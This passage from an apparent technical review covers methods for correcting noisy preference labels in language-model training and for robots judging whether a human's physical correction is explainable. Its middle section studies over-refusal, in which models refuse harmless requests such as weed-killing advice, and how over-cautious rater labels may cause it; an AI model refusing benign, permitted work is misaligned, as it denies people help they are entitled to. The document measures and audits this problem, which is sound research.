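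| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2 | 61.8 | 58.6 | 55.4 | 51.9 |
| Label smoothing | 67.2 | 62.6 | 59.0 | 56.7 | 53.9 |
| Robust DPO | 70.1 | 65.9 | 61.7 | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| FA-DPO | 73.1 | 67.2 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 70.8 |

Robust DPO led the three simpler methods with up to 30% of labels flipped but came last at 40%. This fits the instability described above, although its correction assumes random flips and these weren't random. FA-DPO did slightly better with 40% flipped than with 10%, probably because flips that follow a rule are easy to undo. If nearly all labels on one type of pair are wrong, reversing that whole group restores them. Human errors are unlikely to be so regular. Without added flips, FA-DPO improved accuracy on UltraFeedback by about five points, but an AI judge rated the model's answers no better than those from ordinary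 DPO (win rates of 66.9% and 67.0%).

FA-DPO also helped larger models. With 40% of the labels flipped, it raised the win rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 56.1% to 68.5% and that of Mistral-7B from 35.4% to 59.0%.

### Learning whom to trust

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, a paper at the ICLR conference in 2026, estimate a reliability η for each annotator, the share of that person's labels that are correct. The probability that a particular label is correct is then

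$$w = \frac{P\eta}{P\eta + (1-P)(1-\eta)}$$

Ann, Ben and Cem err on 10%, 20% and 30% of items. If the model gives a label a probability P of 0.1, the probability w that the label is correct is 50% if it came from Ann, 31% if it came from Ben and 21% if it came from Cem. Training uses w as the target in the label-smoothing loss, then sets each annotator's reliability η to the average w of their labels, and repeats. This procedure is called expectation-maximisation. Early on, when P is close to 0.5 for every pair, w is close to η, so the method starts out as label smoothing with a separate target for each annotator.

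RE-PO and FA-DPO update a DPO model identically when they assign a label the same error probability. In RE-PO that probability depends on the annotator, while in FA-DPO it depends on the text. RE-PO therefore suits a dataset with a few careless annotators, and FA-DPO suits one where all annotators struggle with the same kinds of answers. RE-PO needs a record of who gave each label, and many labels from each person.

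Cao and colleagues prove that their procedure, RE-PO, recovers the annotators' true reliabilities if the model's preferences already match the true preferences. If most annotators share a bias, the model learns it, and a careful annotator who disagrees with them gets a low reliability. In tests with two language models and four training methods including DPO, RE-PO usually improved on the standard version of each method, by up to 7.0 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark for chat assistants. It also improved results on MultiPref, a dataset with labels from several annotators.

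When several people label each pair, their disagreements reveal their reliability without help from the language model. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, take this approach in a method called reliability-guided preference optimisation, which they presented at the ICML conference. It alternates between estimating the annotators' reliability and inferring the true preference for each pair. Suppose Ann prefers answer A, while Ben and Cem prefer B. If their errors are independent and neither answer is favoured in advance, the odds for A are

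$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{0.2}{0.8}\times\frac{0.3}{0.7} \approx 0.96$$

Ann's vote therefore nearly balances the other two, and A has a 49% chance of being better. The method then gives more weight in training to pairs that reliable annotators agree on. Huang, Zong and colleagues report better results than widely used baselines. But they assume that each pair has a single true preference. If two groups of users want different things, the method treats their disagreement as unreliable feedback and gives those pairs less weight.

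### Comparing labels with similar answers

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, another ICML paper from 2026, instead checks a label against the model's predictions for similar answers. It works with ratings of single answers, such as safe or unsafe, and not with pairs. Optimal transport is a mathematical method for finding the cheapest way to match two collections of items. Here it matches recorded labels with predicted scores, at a cost of

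$$C_{ij} = \lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2 + \ell(r_i,\hat r_j)$$

The first term measures how much the texts of answers i and j differ, and the second measures how far label i is from the prediction for answer j. If an annotator has marked a dangerous answer as safe, similar answers have low predicted safety and the answers with high predicted safety are about other things, so every possible match for this label makes at least one of the terms large.

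The method, called SelectiveRM, matches only a share κ of the labels and leaves out the ones that match worst, so it partly relies on discarding labels. In its tests, the best κ was about one minus the noise rate. Text similarity and partial matching each improved the results. On HelpSteer with added noise, the model explained 9% of the variation in the correct ratings after ordinary training, 26% with text similarity alone, 28% with partial matching alone and 31% with both.

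This approach relies on correct labels being more consistent with their neighbours than wrong ones. The paper acknowledges that an attacker could defeat it with errors that look consistent. A bias shared by most raters would have the same effect.

### Calibrating the correction with clean labels

A clean set can supply the missing reference. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use one to estimate two error rates for each answer: μ, the chance that a rater marks a good answer as bad, and ν, the chance that a rater marks a bad answer as good. Like SelectiveRM, CleanRM works with ratings of single answers. It converts a recorded rating r, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad, into

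$$\hat r = \frac{r-\nu}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

For example, if μ is 0.1 and ν is 0.3, a "good" rating becomes 1.17 and a "bad" one becomes −0.5. The average rating is then 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 1 for an answer that really is good, and 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5 ≈ 0 for one that really is bad.

Pan and colleagues estimate the two error rates by using optimal transport to match the converted ratings with the clean ones, again accounting for how similar the texts are. They adjust the estimated rates until the two sets of ratings match as closely as possible. The reward model then trains on a corrected loss that extends robust DPO's loss to two error rates, μ and ν. The two losses are the same when μ and ν are equal. CleanRM therefore also becomes unstable when μ + ν approaches 1.

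To test CleanRM, Pan and colleagues held back 5% of the training labels as the clean set and flipped some of the rest. The probability of flipping a label depended on another reward model's prediction for the answer. They compared CleanRM with 20 other correction methods on the same data. The entries are R² on unaltered test labels, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

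| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all labels | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| SelectiveRM, without clean labels | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef, with clean labels | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

The large gap between the two versions of CleanRM is good evidence for estimating error rates separately when they actually vary. TrainRef, the strongest rival, is a fairer comparison for CleanRM than SelectiveRM, which had less information. CleanRM led TrainRef by 0.01 to 0.05. CleanRM did not have the lowest average absolute error on any of the three datasets. On HelpSteer, its error was 0.163, about twice the 0.076 of the best method, which used no clean labels.

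The better reward models also led to safer language models. Pan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with reward models based on PKU-SafeRLHF and measured its safety on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The score was 0.665 with no correction, 0.727 with SelectiveRM, 0.749 with TrainRef and 0.794 with CleanRM. These results aren't comparable with those for FA-DPO or RE-PO, which learn from pairs of answers and were tested with different kinds of noise.

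CleanRM's clean set was larger than "a few" labels might suggest. It was 5% of the data, which is roughly 1,400 of HelpSteer's 28,000 or so rated answers and 5,900 of PKU-SafeRLHF's 118,000 or so. Performance levelled off at around 60% of the clean set, which would be more than 800 labels for HelpSteer. The clean labels were original labels that the researchers had left unflipped, so they followed the same standard as the test labels. Experts who build a clean set by hand may interpret the instructions differently from the people who will judge the finished system, and CleanRM would then correct the ratings towards the experts' interpretation.

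## Preference labels that lean too cautious or too permissive

Suppose a user asks a chat assistant how to kill the weeds between paving stones. One answer suggests boiling water and a stiff brush, and the other refuses because the question mentions killing. If the developer's policy allows gardening advice, a rater who prefers the refusal gives an over-conservative label. Suppose another user asks how to get into a neighbour's email account. One answer refuses, and the other gives a clear, well-organised guide. A rater who prefers the guide because it is better written gives an over-aggressive label.

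Overly cautious labels can teach a model to over-refuse. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) defines over-refusal as refusing a benign task, even if the text involved is sensitive or harmful, so a model that won't translate a threatening letter for its recipient is over-refusing. It also counts indirect refusals, in which the model offers alternatives without answering the question. These are easy to miss because a rater may like their politeness.

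### Why surprise does not reveal a shared lean

Suppose 50 harmless prompts contain alarming words such as "kill" or "attack", and raters prefer the refusal on 34 of them. The reward model learns to prefer refusals on such prompts. As with the hard items discussed earlier, a filter that discards the most surprising labels then removes the 16 correct labels first, leaving only labels that favour refusing.

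Training can also strengthen a lean in the labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) looked for biases in the human preferences in the Skywork data used to train four reward models. It warns that a modest bias in the labels may become much stronger in a reward model's choices.

Asking raters to confirm their labels is a weak check. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's recorded preferences between texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed.

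### Removing inconsistent raters

Another approach is to look for raters whose judgments are inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues (ICML 2026) tried this on two datasets. The first, PRISM, consists of scores for chatbot answers and includes the repeated greeting described earlier. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) collected the second, *PluriHarms*, by asking 100 people to rate how harmful 150 prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants saw only the prompts, not any answers.

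PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues had to measure inconsistency indirectly. Three language models sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and the researchers kept only the assignments on which all three agreed. For each person and each theme with at least five rated prompts, they then calculated

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance in random sets of the same person's ratings}}$$

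A value near 1 means the person's ratings within a theme are no more alike than ratings picked at random. Dividing by each person's variance also removes much of the advantage of someone who scores everything close to 100.

The researchers split the raters at the median for consistency, and the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13 points higher, the gap mentioned earlier. They also simulated small annotation teams by repeatedly drawing five raters and taking a majority vote, counting scores above 50 as harmful. According to the abstract, removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

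The appendix gives smaller numbers. Using only the consistent half changed 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%), and using only the inconsistent half changed 11 (7.3%). These total 28 (18.7%), so the headline figure seems to be the sum of two separate experiments' results. The abstract also describes the 13-point gap between the halves as a shift in the average rating. But the average for all raters lies midway between the two halves, so removing one half shifts it by only about 6.6 points.

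### Correction or new bias?

The inconsistent raters were more permissive, but the stricter raters weren't necessarily more accurate, because the measure may favour people who judge a prompt by its topic. Suppose five privacy prompts range from an innocent question to a plan for identity theft. Dana rates them 80, 85, 90, 85 and 80, a variance of 14, while Eli rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, a variance of 800. If random sets of five prompts have a variance of 800 for both people, dividing by that figure gives Dana an inconsistency of 0.02 and Eli an inconsistency of 1. Eli's ratings count as no better than random, even though they put the prompts in the right order. A filter that kept Dana and removed Eli would favour judging prompts by topic, which leads to over-refusal.

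This could easily happen in PluriHarms, because many of its prompts are borderline by design. Li, Mire and colleagues had a language model write versions of each request at 11 levels, from benign to clearly harmful, and then chose 64% of the final set from the middle three levels. Verdicts on such prompts change easily. If 55% of raters consider a prompt harmful, a majority of five randomly chosen raters will still call it harmless 41% of the time. Some verdicts would therefore change if a developer removed any half of the raters, though probably fewer in an ordinary dataset with fewer borderline prompts.

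Ghafouri and colleagues also found better evidence that some of the ratings are unreliable. They compared ratings of three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, which tests inconsistency more directly than the variance within a theme does. They found that 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. However, the researchers didn't use these comparisons to split the raters.

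The filter probably doesn't work by removing one demographic group. Age, education, politics and other traits explained little or none of the variation in inconsistency, although the study can't rule out small effects. Li, Mire and colleagues treat disagreement about harm as information about people's values.

Experts could check whether the filter corrected the verdicts by applying a written policy to the 17 prompts whose verdicts changed. If the new verdict matched the policy on 14 of them, the filter would mostly have made corrections. If it matched on only five, the filter would have added more errors than it removed. Even then, a harm rating for a request doesn't determine which answer should be preferred, since a worrying question may deserve a careful partial answer. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether their filter would improve a reward model.

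### Tracing over-refusal to labels

Direct evidence that preference labels cause over-refusal is scarce. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) looked for biases in preference data and concluded that refusal was not a strong factor in which response people chose. That counts against the idea that raters reward refusals everywhere, but an overall refusal rate can hide labels that are too cautious on some prompts and too permissive on others.

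Suppose raters compare a refusal with a full answer on each of 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts. Perfect raters prefer the refusal on none of the harmless prompts and all of the harmful ones. Poor raters prefer it on 40 of the harmless prompts and 60 of the harmful ones. Refusals win half of all comparisons in both cases, although 40% of the poor raters' labels are wrong.

To test whether overly cautious labels are causing a model to refuse harmless prompts, a developer could correct only the suspect labels, retrain the model and count its refusals on new harmless prompts. If the count hardly changes, the cause is probably something else, such as the example answers used to train the model before any preference data.

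### Written rules

With a written policy, reviewers can check a label without asking what most raters would have chosen. In 2024 OpenAI described rule-based rewards, a method in which a language model checks answers against written rules and the results contribute to the reward. For the weeds question, the rules could be "the request is harmless" and "the answer refuses", with a penalty when both are true. Applying the same rules to every answer removes differences between raters, but a badly written rule introduces its own lean toward caution or permissiveness.

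Developers can also derive rules from the labels. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) summarises a set of preferences as written principles that people can inspect for bias. If one principle were "prefer the answer that declines when the request mentions violence", the developer would know to check the labels on requests that mention violence.

### Separate questions

*Safe RLHF* (2023) asked raters about helpfulness and safety separately, which improved agreement between them. It then trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, and limited how much harm the language model could do to get a higher reward. Separating the two matters because one overall score can hide specific failures. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that overall scores gave little weight to factual errors. It also found that raters struggled to judge criteria separately, so each question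 still needs precise instructions and examples.

Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, applied the idea to machines that move. For each pair of movement clips, one label records which clip makes better progress, and two more record whether each clip is safe. Their method, PreSA, trains a controller π directly on these labels:

$$\min_{\pi}\; L_{\text{pref}}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[P_{\pi}(\text{recorded safety label})\big] \ge \delta$$

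The loss L is low when the controller favours the movements that people preferred. P is high when the controller is more likely than average to produce clips labelled safe and less likely to produce clips labelled unsafe. The developer sets the balance with δ after collecting the labels. For a simulated rolling ball, raising δ from 0.55 to 0.95 cut the safety cost from 1.94 to 0.09 (the limit is 1) but also lowered the reward from 0.35 to 0.19.

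Most of the tests used labels computed from known rewards and costs. The next table shows averages over eight simulated tasks.

| Use of the labels | Reward | Safety cost (limit 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Progress and safety kept separate | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| Merged, so that a clip is good only if it is both preferred and safe | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Kept separate, after deleting pairs with an unsafe winner | 0.05 | 1.77 |

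The bottom row shows that a filter meant to remove over-aggressive labels can make the controller worse. The filter deleted pairs in which the unsafe clip won, but those labels correctly answered the question about progress. Without these examples of good progress in unsafe clips, the controller had less chance to learn which part of the behaviour to keep. Having less data probably doesn't explain the damage, since 500 unfiltered pairs gave a reward of 0.43 and a cost of 1.09.

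Random errors in safety labels and progress labels also had different effects. Gong and colleagues flipped 30% of the safety labels on four tasks, which pushed two of them over the cost limit. Flipping 30% of the progress labels left all four within the limit but lowered the reward on three. These results suggest that reviewers who are short of time should check the safety labels first. The tests don't cover errors that lean in the same direction.

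People labelled clips in only two tasks, both in a driving simulator. The controller trained on separate labels drove safely 85% of the time, compared with 77% for one trained on a single overall preference. The test used ten drives from each of three training runs, so the eight-point gap could be due to chance. The separate labels also gave the controller more information.

### Paired test prompts

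Two kinds of prompt pair help reveal whether raters lean too cautious or too permissive. The first kind pairs similarly worded requests that call for different responses, such as how to kill weeds and how to kill a neighbour's dog. Raters who prefer refusals to both are probably reacting to the word "kill". The second kind words the same request in two ways, so the right response stays the same.

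The reworded pairs from PluriHarms show why the auditor should look at averages as well as individual ratings. On a pair about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of people changed their rating by more than 30 points, but the average only rose from 48.2 to 49.3 because individual changes largely cancelled out. On the reactor pair, 24% changed their rating by that much and the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7, which shows a shared response to the wording.

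The prompts in a pair should differ in only one relevant way. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) compares a model's refusals across nationalities and notes that prompts about North Koreans may trigger refusals because of sanctions, not bias against the nationality.

### An audit in both directions

For the audit, the developer collects 200 harmless and 200 harmful prompts and pairs each with one clear refusal and one full answer. The harmless prompts include the earlier 50 that contain alarming words. Experts use the written policy to sort the prompts, taking the same precautions as for a clean set.

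Suppose the raters wrongly prefer the refusal on 36 harmless prompts, including 34 of the 50 that contain alarming words. On the harmful prompts, they wrongly prefer the full answer 14 times. The developer then runs a surprise-based filter, which discards 30 labels.

| | Harmless prompts, refusal wrongly preferred | Harmful prompts, answer wrongly preferred | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 36 of 200 (18%) | 14 of 200 (7%) | 50 of 400 (12.5%) |
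| After filtering | 34 of 182 (19%) | 2 of 188 (1%) | 36 of 370 (9.7%) |

The total error rate improves, but the filter corrected only the permissive errors. It discarded two wrong labels on ordinary harmless prompts and all 16 correct labels on the alarming ones, so every remaining label on the alarming prompts favours refusal. A developer who looked only at the last column would probably approve this filter.

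Before filtering, the two error rates differ by 11 points, give or take about six, which is good evidence of a lean towards caution. The 68% error rate on the alarming prompts could be off by 13 points because there are only 50 of them, but most of those labels are still probably wrong. Correcting every harmless prompt for the overall 18% error rate would correct too little for this group and too much for the other 150, where only two labels are wrong. A better fix would be for trained raters to relabel the alarming prompts under a clearer rule.

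The same two counts are also useful for evaluating the finished model. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 11,000 prompts. The model failed to refuse 37.3% of the harmful ones and wrongly refused 1.2% of the harmless ones. A combined error rate of about 19% would hide that almost all of the errors were permissive. The figures don't show whether preference labels caused the errors.

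Counting refusals introduces some error. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed on 90–95% of responses to XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and many of the disputed responses complied only in part. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that an automatic classifier agreed with people on 97% of full refusals but only 49% of partial ones. The auditor should therefore record partial refusals in their own column and have a person review them. The auditor should also check that refusals aren't removed before scoring, as they are in some evaluations, because a model that refuses too often would then look fine.

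## Checking a physical correction before a robot learns from it

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup past someone who pushes it sideways, away from their body, and the push also lowers the arm by 3 cm. If the robot's objective has a weight for height above the table but none for distance from people, the robot can only learn from the push to carry cups lower. The person didn't ask for that, even though they pushed deliberately and in the right direction.

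The problem is the robot's hypothesis space, the set of objectives or constraints it can represent. Most learning rules select the hypothesis that best explains a push, but even that one may explain it poorly. Keeping a probability for every hypothesis doesn't help, because the probabilities add up to one even if every hypothesis is wrong. So before learning from a push, the robot should check whether any hypothesis explains it well.

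### Comparing a push with the least effort needed

Someone who wants a robot to hold a cup lower will mostly push down. If they push hard sideways and the cup sinks a little, they probably weren't thinking about height. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues turned this idea into a test in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) and developed it further in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020).

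When the robot senses a push, it works out the path that the person seems to want, using the path-bending formula described earlier, and adds up that path's features. It then searches for the smallest push that would have produced the same feature totals. The robot's confidence that it understands the push is

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u_H\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)}$$

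where u_H is the actual push, u* is the smallest equivalent push, k is the number of separate forces or torques in a push, and λ sets how much people dislike effort.

The formula comes from the model of a noisy person described earlier, with an added number β that sets how strongly the person favours low-cost actions. At zero the person acts at random, and at very high values they act almost perfectly. Most methods fix β in advance, whereas this one looks for the value that makes the observed push most probable. Writing E for the wasted effort (the difference in brackets above), the logarithm of that probability is, apart from a constant,

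$$\frac{k}{2}\ln\beta - \beta\lambda E$$

Its slope is zero when β equals k/(2λE), which is the formula above.

In a simplified example, a robot models only height, with k = 2 and λ = 1, and only the downward part of a push changes the height.

| Push | Smallest push with the same effect on height | Wasted effort E | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 N down, 2 N sideways | 8 N down | 4 | 0.25 |
| 2 N down, 8 N sideways | 2 N down | 64 | 0.016 |
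| 16 N down, 4 N sideways | 16 N down | 16 | 0.063 |

The test gives the mostly sideways push one sixteenth of the confidence it gives the mostly downward one. However, the push in the bottom row gets only a quarter of the confidence of the one in the top row, even though it is in the same direction and twice as hard. This is a weakness, because a strong person seems harder to understand than a gentle one with the same aim.

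The confidence values have no fixed scale, so the robot needs examples to interpret them. Bobu and colleagues collected pushes toward goals the robot could represent and pushes toward goals it could not, and measured how often each confidence value occurred in each group. If a value is four times as common in the first group as in the second, and a new push is equally likely beforehand to belong to either group, the probability p that the robot can represent the goal behind a new push with that value is 0.8.

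### Shrinking the update

The robot then learns less from pushes that it probably can't explain. For a single feature whose total changes by Δ, the new weight is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha w \Delta, \qquad w = \frac{p\,e^{-\theta_{\text{new}}\Delta}}{p\,e^{-\theta_{\text{new}}\Delta} + (1-p)\sqrt{\nu/\pi}\;e^{-\nu\Delta^2}}$$

The sign is minus because θ now measures cost, not reward. The factor w is 1 when p is 1, which gives the ordinary update, and 0 when p is 0, which leaves the weight unchanged. Since the new weight appears on both sides of the equation, the robot has to solve it numerically.

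The term with ν treats an unexplained push as random noise that usually leaves the feature totals nearly unchanged. With p = 0.1, ν = 1, a starting weight of zero and a step size α of 0.1, a push that changes the feature total by 0.5 gives w = 0.20, so the robot makes a fifth of the ordinary update. If the total changes by 3, as in the earlier coffee mug example, w is above 0.99, because such a large change hardly ever happens under the noise model. The robot could therefore make almost the full update after a hard knock from an elbow. Bobu and colleagues warn that the method stops detecting unexplained pushes if ν is much too high or much too low, and that they have no automatic way to set it.

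### Experiments with a robot arm

For the calibration data, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to push a seven-joint arm once during each run while it carried a cup. The participants tried to change the cup's distance from the table, its distance from their body, or its angle. The robot didn't learn during these runs. Afterwards the researchers recalculated the confidence for robots whose models included different subsets of the features, so the same push could count as explained for one robot and unexplained for another.

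Confidence was significantly higher for pushes that could be explained by features the robot knew about, while unexplained pushes scored close to zero. But scores for explained pushes varied widely because some people pushed less accurately than others, so a low score can also come from an inaccurate push about a feature the robot knows. The unexplained pushes still changed the known features enough to teach an ordinary learner the wrong thing.

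In the user study, another 12 people taught the arm in real time. It carried the cup too high in two tasks and held it at the wrong angle in the other two. In each pair, the robot's feature set included the relevant feature for one task but not for the other. When the feature was missing, participants also had to undo any unwanted changes their pushes caused.

On the tasks with a missing feature, the robot that checked its confidence got significantly closer to the desired feature totals than one that learned from every push, and its weights shifted less. On the other tasks, the study found no significant difference. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the check, but they didn't rate the robot as better at completing or understanding the task. That makes sense because the check can only prevent wrong learning, not teach the robot to hold a cup upright when nothing in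 its objective describes the cup's angle.

Both papers report the same study, so they count as one piece of evidence. Twelve people are too few to show that the check never slows down learning from good corrections. Since the calibration pushes involved the same kinds of correction as the study, a developer with a different robot or different features would have to collect new calibration pushes.

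### False matches and false alarms

The 2020 paper also applies the idea to demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through a whole movement. The robot's model included efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. Twelve people gave demonstrations in each of four situations.

| What people tried to do | Did the robot know the feature? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | High confidence in the right objective for 10 of 12 demonstrations |
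| Keep the cup away from their body | No | Low confidence in every objective |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | High confidence in avoiding the laptop for some demonstrations |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from a single demonstration, but the right one from all 12 |

When people started from the other position, some of the movements that avoided their body also happened to avoid the laptop. Avoiding the laptop explained those movements well, so the robot misinterpreted them. Physical corrections have the same problem whenever two features tend to change together.

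The table task went wrong for a different reason. The robot's objective added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole path, so the optimal movement was to drop straight to the table and slide along it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which is more natural but inefficient under that objective. The robot had the right feature but the wrong model of how people would demonstrate it. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell this problem from a missing feature.

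A robot with more features still needs to check corrections, and the check is harder. With 50 features, it can find some combination that fits almost any single push. Only a varied set of corrections can then reveal a wrong explanation, because one that fits a single push is less likely to fit them all.

### What to do with an unexplained push

Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with someone, for example to carry a table, should stop and ask for clarification when its confidence is low under every hypothesis. An assistive robot that gets occasional corrections could instead discard the correction and continue its task.

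The robot should discard an accidental push, but the confidence score doesn't distinguish one from a deliberate correction that the robot can't represent. A developer can tell them apart by saving the discarded pushes and looking for a pattern. Accidental pushes should point in all directions. If 30 discarded pushes all move the cup away from whoever is sitting nearest, the robot probably lacks a feature for distance from people, and the developer should add it.

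Speech can also clarify what a push was meant to correct, so *QuickLAP* (2026) combines it with physical corrections. Suppose a push lowers the cup and moves it away from the person by similar amounts, so the robot considers the two explanations equally likely. The person also says "not so close to me". If people are nine times as likely to say this when they care about distance as when they care about height, the probability that this person cares about distance rises from 50% to 90%. The words help even if the robot has no feature for distance, because a developer who reads the log will know which feature to add.

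### Changing one feature at a time

Even when the robot has the right feature, a push often changes other features too. A person who presses a cup down may also tilt it, and an ordinary update then changes the weights on both height and angle. The person would have to push again to restore the angle, and might raise the cup while doing so.

A simple remedy is to change only the weight of the feature that best matches the push. Mehta, Meng and colleagues note in *StROL* that this filters out some accidental effects but slows learning, because the robot learns about only one feature at a time. Someone who wants the cup both lower and more upright has to make a separate push for each change.

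A robot that updates only one feature at a time still needs the confidence test. In the opening example, height was the only feature available, so it would have been the best match even for a push that had nothing to do with height. The two checks can be used together, and Bobu and colleagues already calculate confidence separately for each feature because people tend to change several by accident.

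### Tracking uncertainty

A fixed step size gives a robot's hundredth correction as much influence as its first. In *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018), the step shrinks as the robot becomes surer of a preference. The method is a Kalman filter, a standard technique for combining noisy measurements. For a single weight with uncertainty P (a variance), the update is

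$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + K\,\big(\Phi(\text{corrected path}) - \Phi(\text{planned path})\big), \qquad K = \frac{PH}{H^2P+N}, \qquad P_{\text{new}} = (1-KH)P$$

H is how much the feature total would change if the person's preference changed slightly, and N is the noise in their corrections. The full version also adds a little uncertainty each time, since people may change their minds. Without that addition, if P, H and N all start at 1, the step K is 0.50 for the first correction, 0.33 for the second, 0.25 for the third and 0.09 by the tenth. The estimate is then close to an average of all the corrections, so one accidental knock among ten has a limited effect. With a fixed step of 0.50, the latest correction would always make up half of the estimate.

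While learning, the robot can also use its uncertainty to choose starting positions from which a correction would be most informative. Once people stop correcting it, it can plan for the least favourable preference within about one standard deviation of its estimate, so if it is unsure whether someone minds coffee passing over the table, it goes around.

However, the formula for P does not include what the person did. In the same surroundings and with the same plan, a push that contradicts all the earlier ones reduces the uncertainty just as much as a push that agrees with them. A robot can therefore end up with very low uncertainty about an average that nobody wanted. This kind of uncertainty measures how much data the robot has, so the confidence test is still needed to check whether the data make sense.

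Losey and O'Malley tested the Kalman filter only in simulation. The simulated person corrected the path by moving its most misplaced point towards where it should be. The filter learned faster than the ordinary rule, even though these corrections broke its assumption that noise is random and unbiased. But every correction improved the path, so the simulation doesn't show what happens when a correction makes it worse.

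### StROL: designing the rule around human error

Mehta and colleagues start from a condition that any useful update must meet. If e is the gap between the true weights and the robot's estimate, and the learning rule changes the estimate by αg, the estimate gets closer to the truth only when

$$\alpha^2\lVert g\rVert^2 - 2\alpha\,(e\cdot g) < 0$$

For a single weight, this means the update must go in the right direction and be less than twice the remaining error, the same limit as for the overshooting pushes described earlier. A person who pushes too hard near the end of teaching can therefore make the learned weight swing back and forth around the correct value without settling.

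StROL adds a correction term to the learning rule so that more human actions meet this condition. The term is a small neural network trained before the robot interacts with anyone. The designer supplies a list of likely preferences, such as "avoid the pitcher" and "ignore the pitcher", and a model of how people err. The training program draws a true preference from the list, simulates a noisy push meant to teach it, and adjusts the network to make the left side of the inequality as negative as possible on average.

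In the experiments, Mehta and colleagues kept the added term no larger than the original update, so the network could cancel or double an update but never reverse it. Without this limit, someone with different preferences might be unable to teach the robot, because StROL draws the estimate towards preferences that the designer expected.

In simulated driving and robot arm tasks, StROL clearly beat ordinary updates, one-feature updates and Bobu and colleagues' method when the simulated people behaved as expected. With 50% noise and 50% bias, its advantage largely disappeared in the driving task but remained in the arm task. When people's preferences came from outside the expected list, StROL did about as well as the others.

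A user study with 12 people and a real arm compared StROL with one-feature updates and Bobu and colleagues' method. Participants taught three tasks, such as carrying a cup to a plate while keeping it low and away from a pitcher. With StROL, they spent less time correcting the robot, and its final behaviour was closer to the target. With each of the other methods, some participants gave up after a few corrections. However, the list of likely preferences included two of the three tasks, which gave StROL information that the other methods lacked. In the simulations, every method also had all the relevant features, so this comparison provides little evidence about how StROL handles a push that no hypothesis explains.

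### Treating a correction as a set of acceptable actions

The methods so far change weights in an objective. Many robots instead learn a controller directly by imitating what the person did, and imitation treats each correction as exactly right. Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2026), in *From Action Labels to Sets*, relax this assumption with a method called CLIC. They assume only that the right action lies somewhere in a region around the correction. If the robot chose action a_r and the person replaced it with a_h, the region is

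$$\{\,a : \lVert a - a_h\rVert \le (1-\varepsilon)\,\lVert a_r - a_h\rVert\,\}$$

Suppose the robot moves its hand to 0 cm, the person moves it to 10 cm, and the best position is 7 cm. Imitation trains the robot to go to 10 cm. With ε = 0.4, CLIC accepts any position within 6 cm of the person's correction, a range of 4 to 16 cm. If the robot later goes to 12 cm and the person moves it back to 6 cm, the new range is 2.4 to 9.6 cm. The ranges overlap from 4 to 9.6 cm, which includes the best position even though neither correction was exact.

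The tolerance is proportional to the size of the correction. A 10 cm correction can be wrong by 6 cm, and a 1 cm correction by 6 mm. For a correction that gives only a direction, CLIC uses a cone that opens in the direction the person pushed, and a wider cone allows for worse aim. The designer sets both tolerances. A region that is too small has the same problem as imitation, and one that is too large teaches the robot very little.

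Li and colleagues prove that the overlap shrinks to the best actions if the robot keeps trying actions inside it, the person has some chance of correcting every poor action, and each region contains at least one of the best actions. An accidental knock violates the last condition. If someone's elbow moves the robot's hand from 7 cm to 17 cm, the region runs from 11 cm to 23 cm. It misses the second region, so no position lies in all three. CLIC avoids a complete failure by giving the regions soft edges and training the controller to put as much probability as it can inside all of them, so one bad region is weighed against the good ones. Li and colleagues report that, in simulation and on real robots, CLIC was competitive with leading methods when the corrections were accurate and much more robust when they were noisy or incomplete.

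### Using corrections to rule out hypotheses

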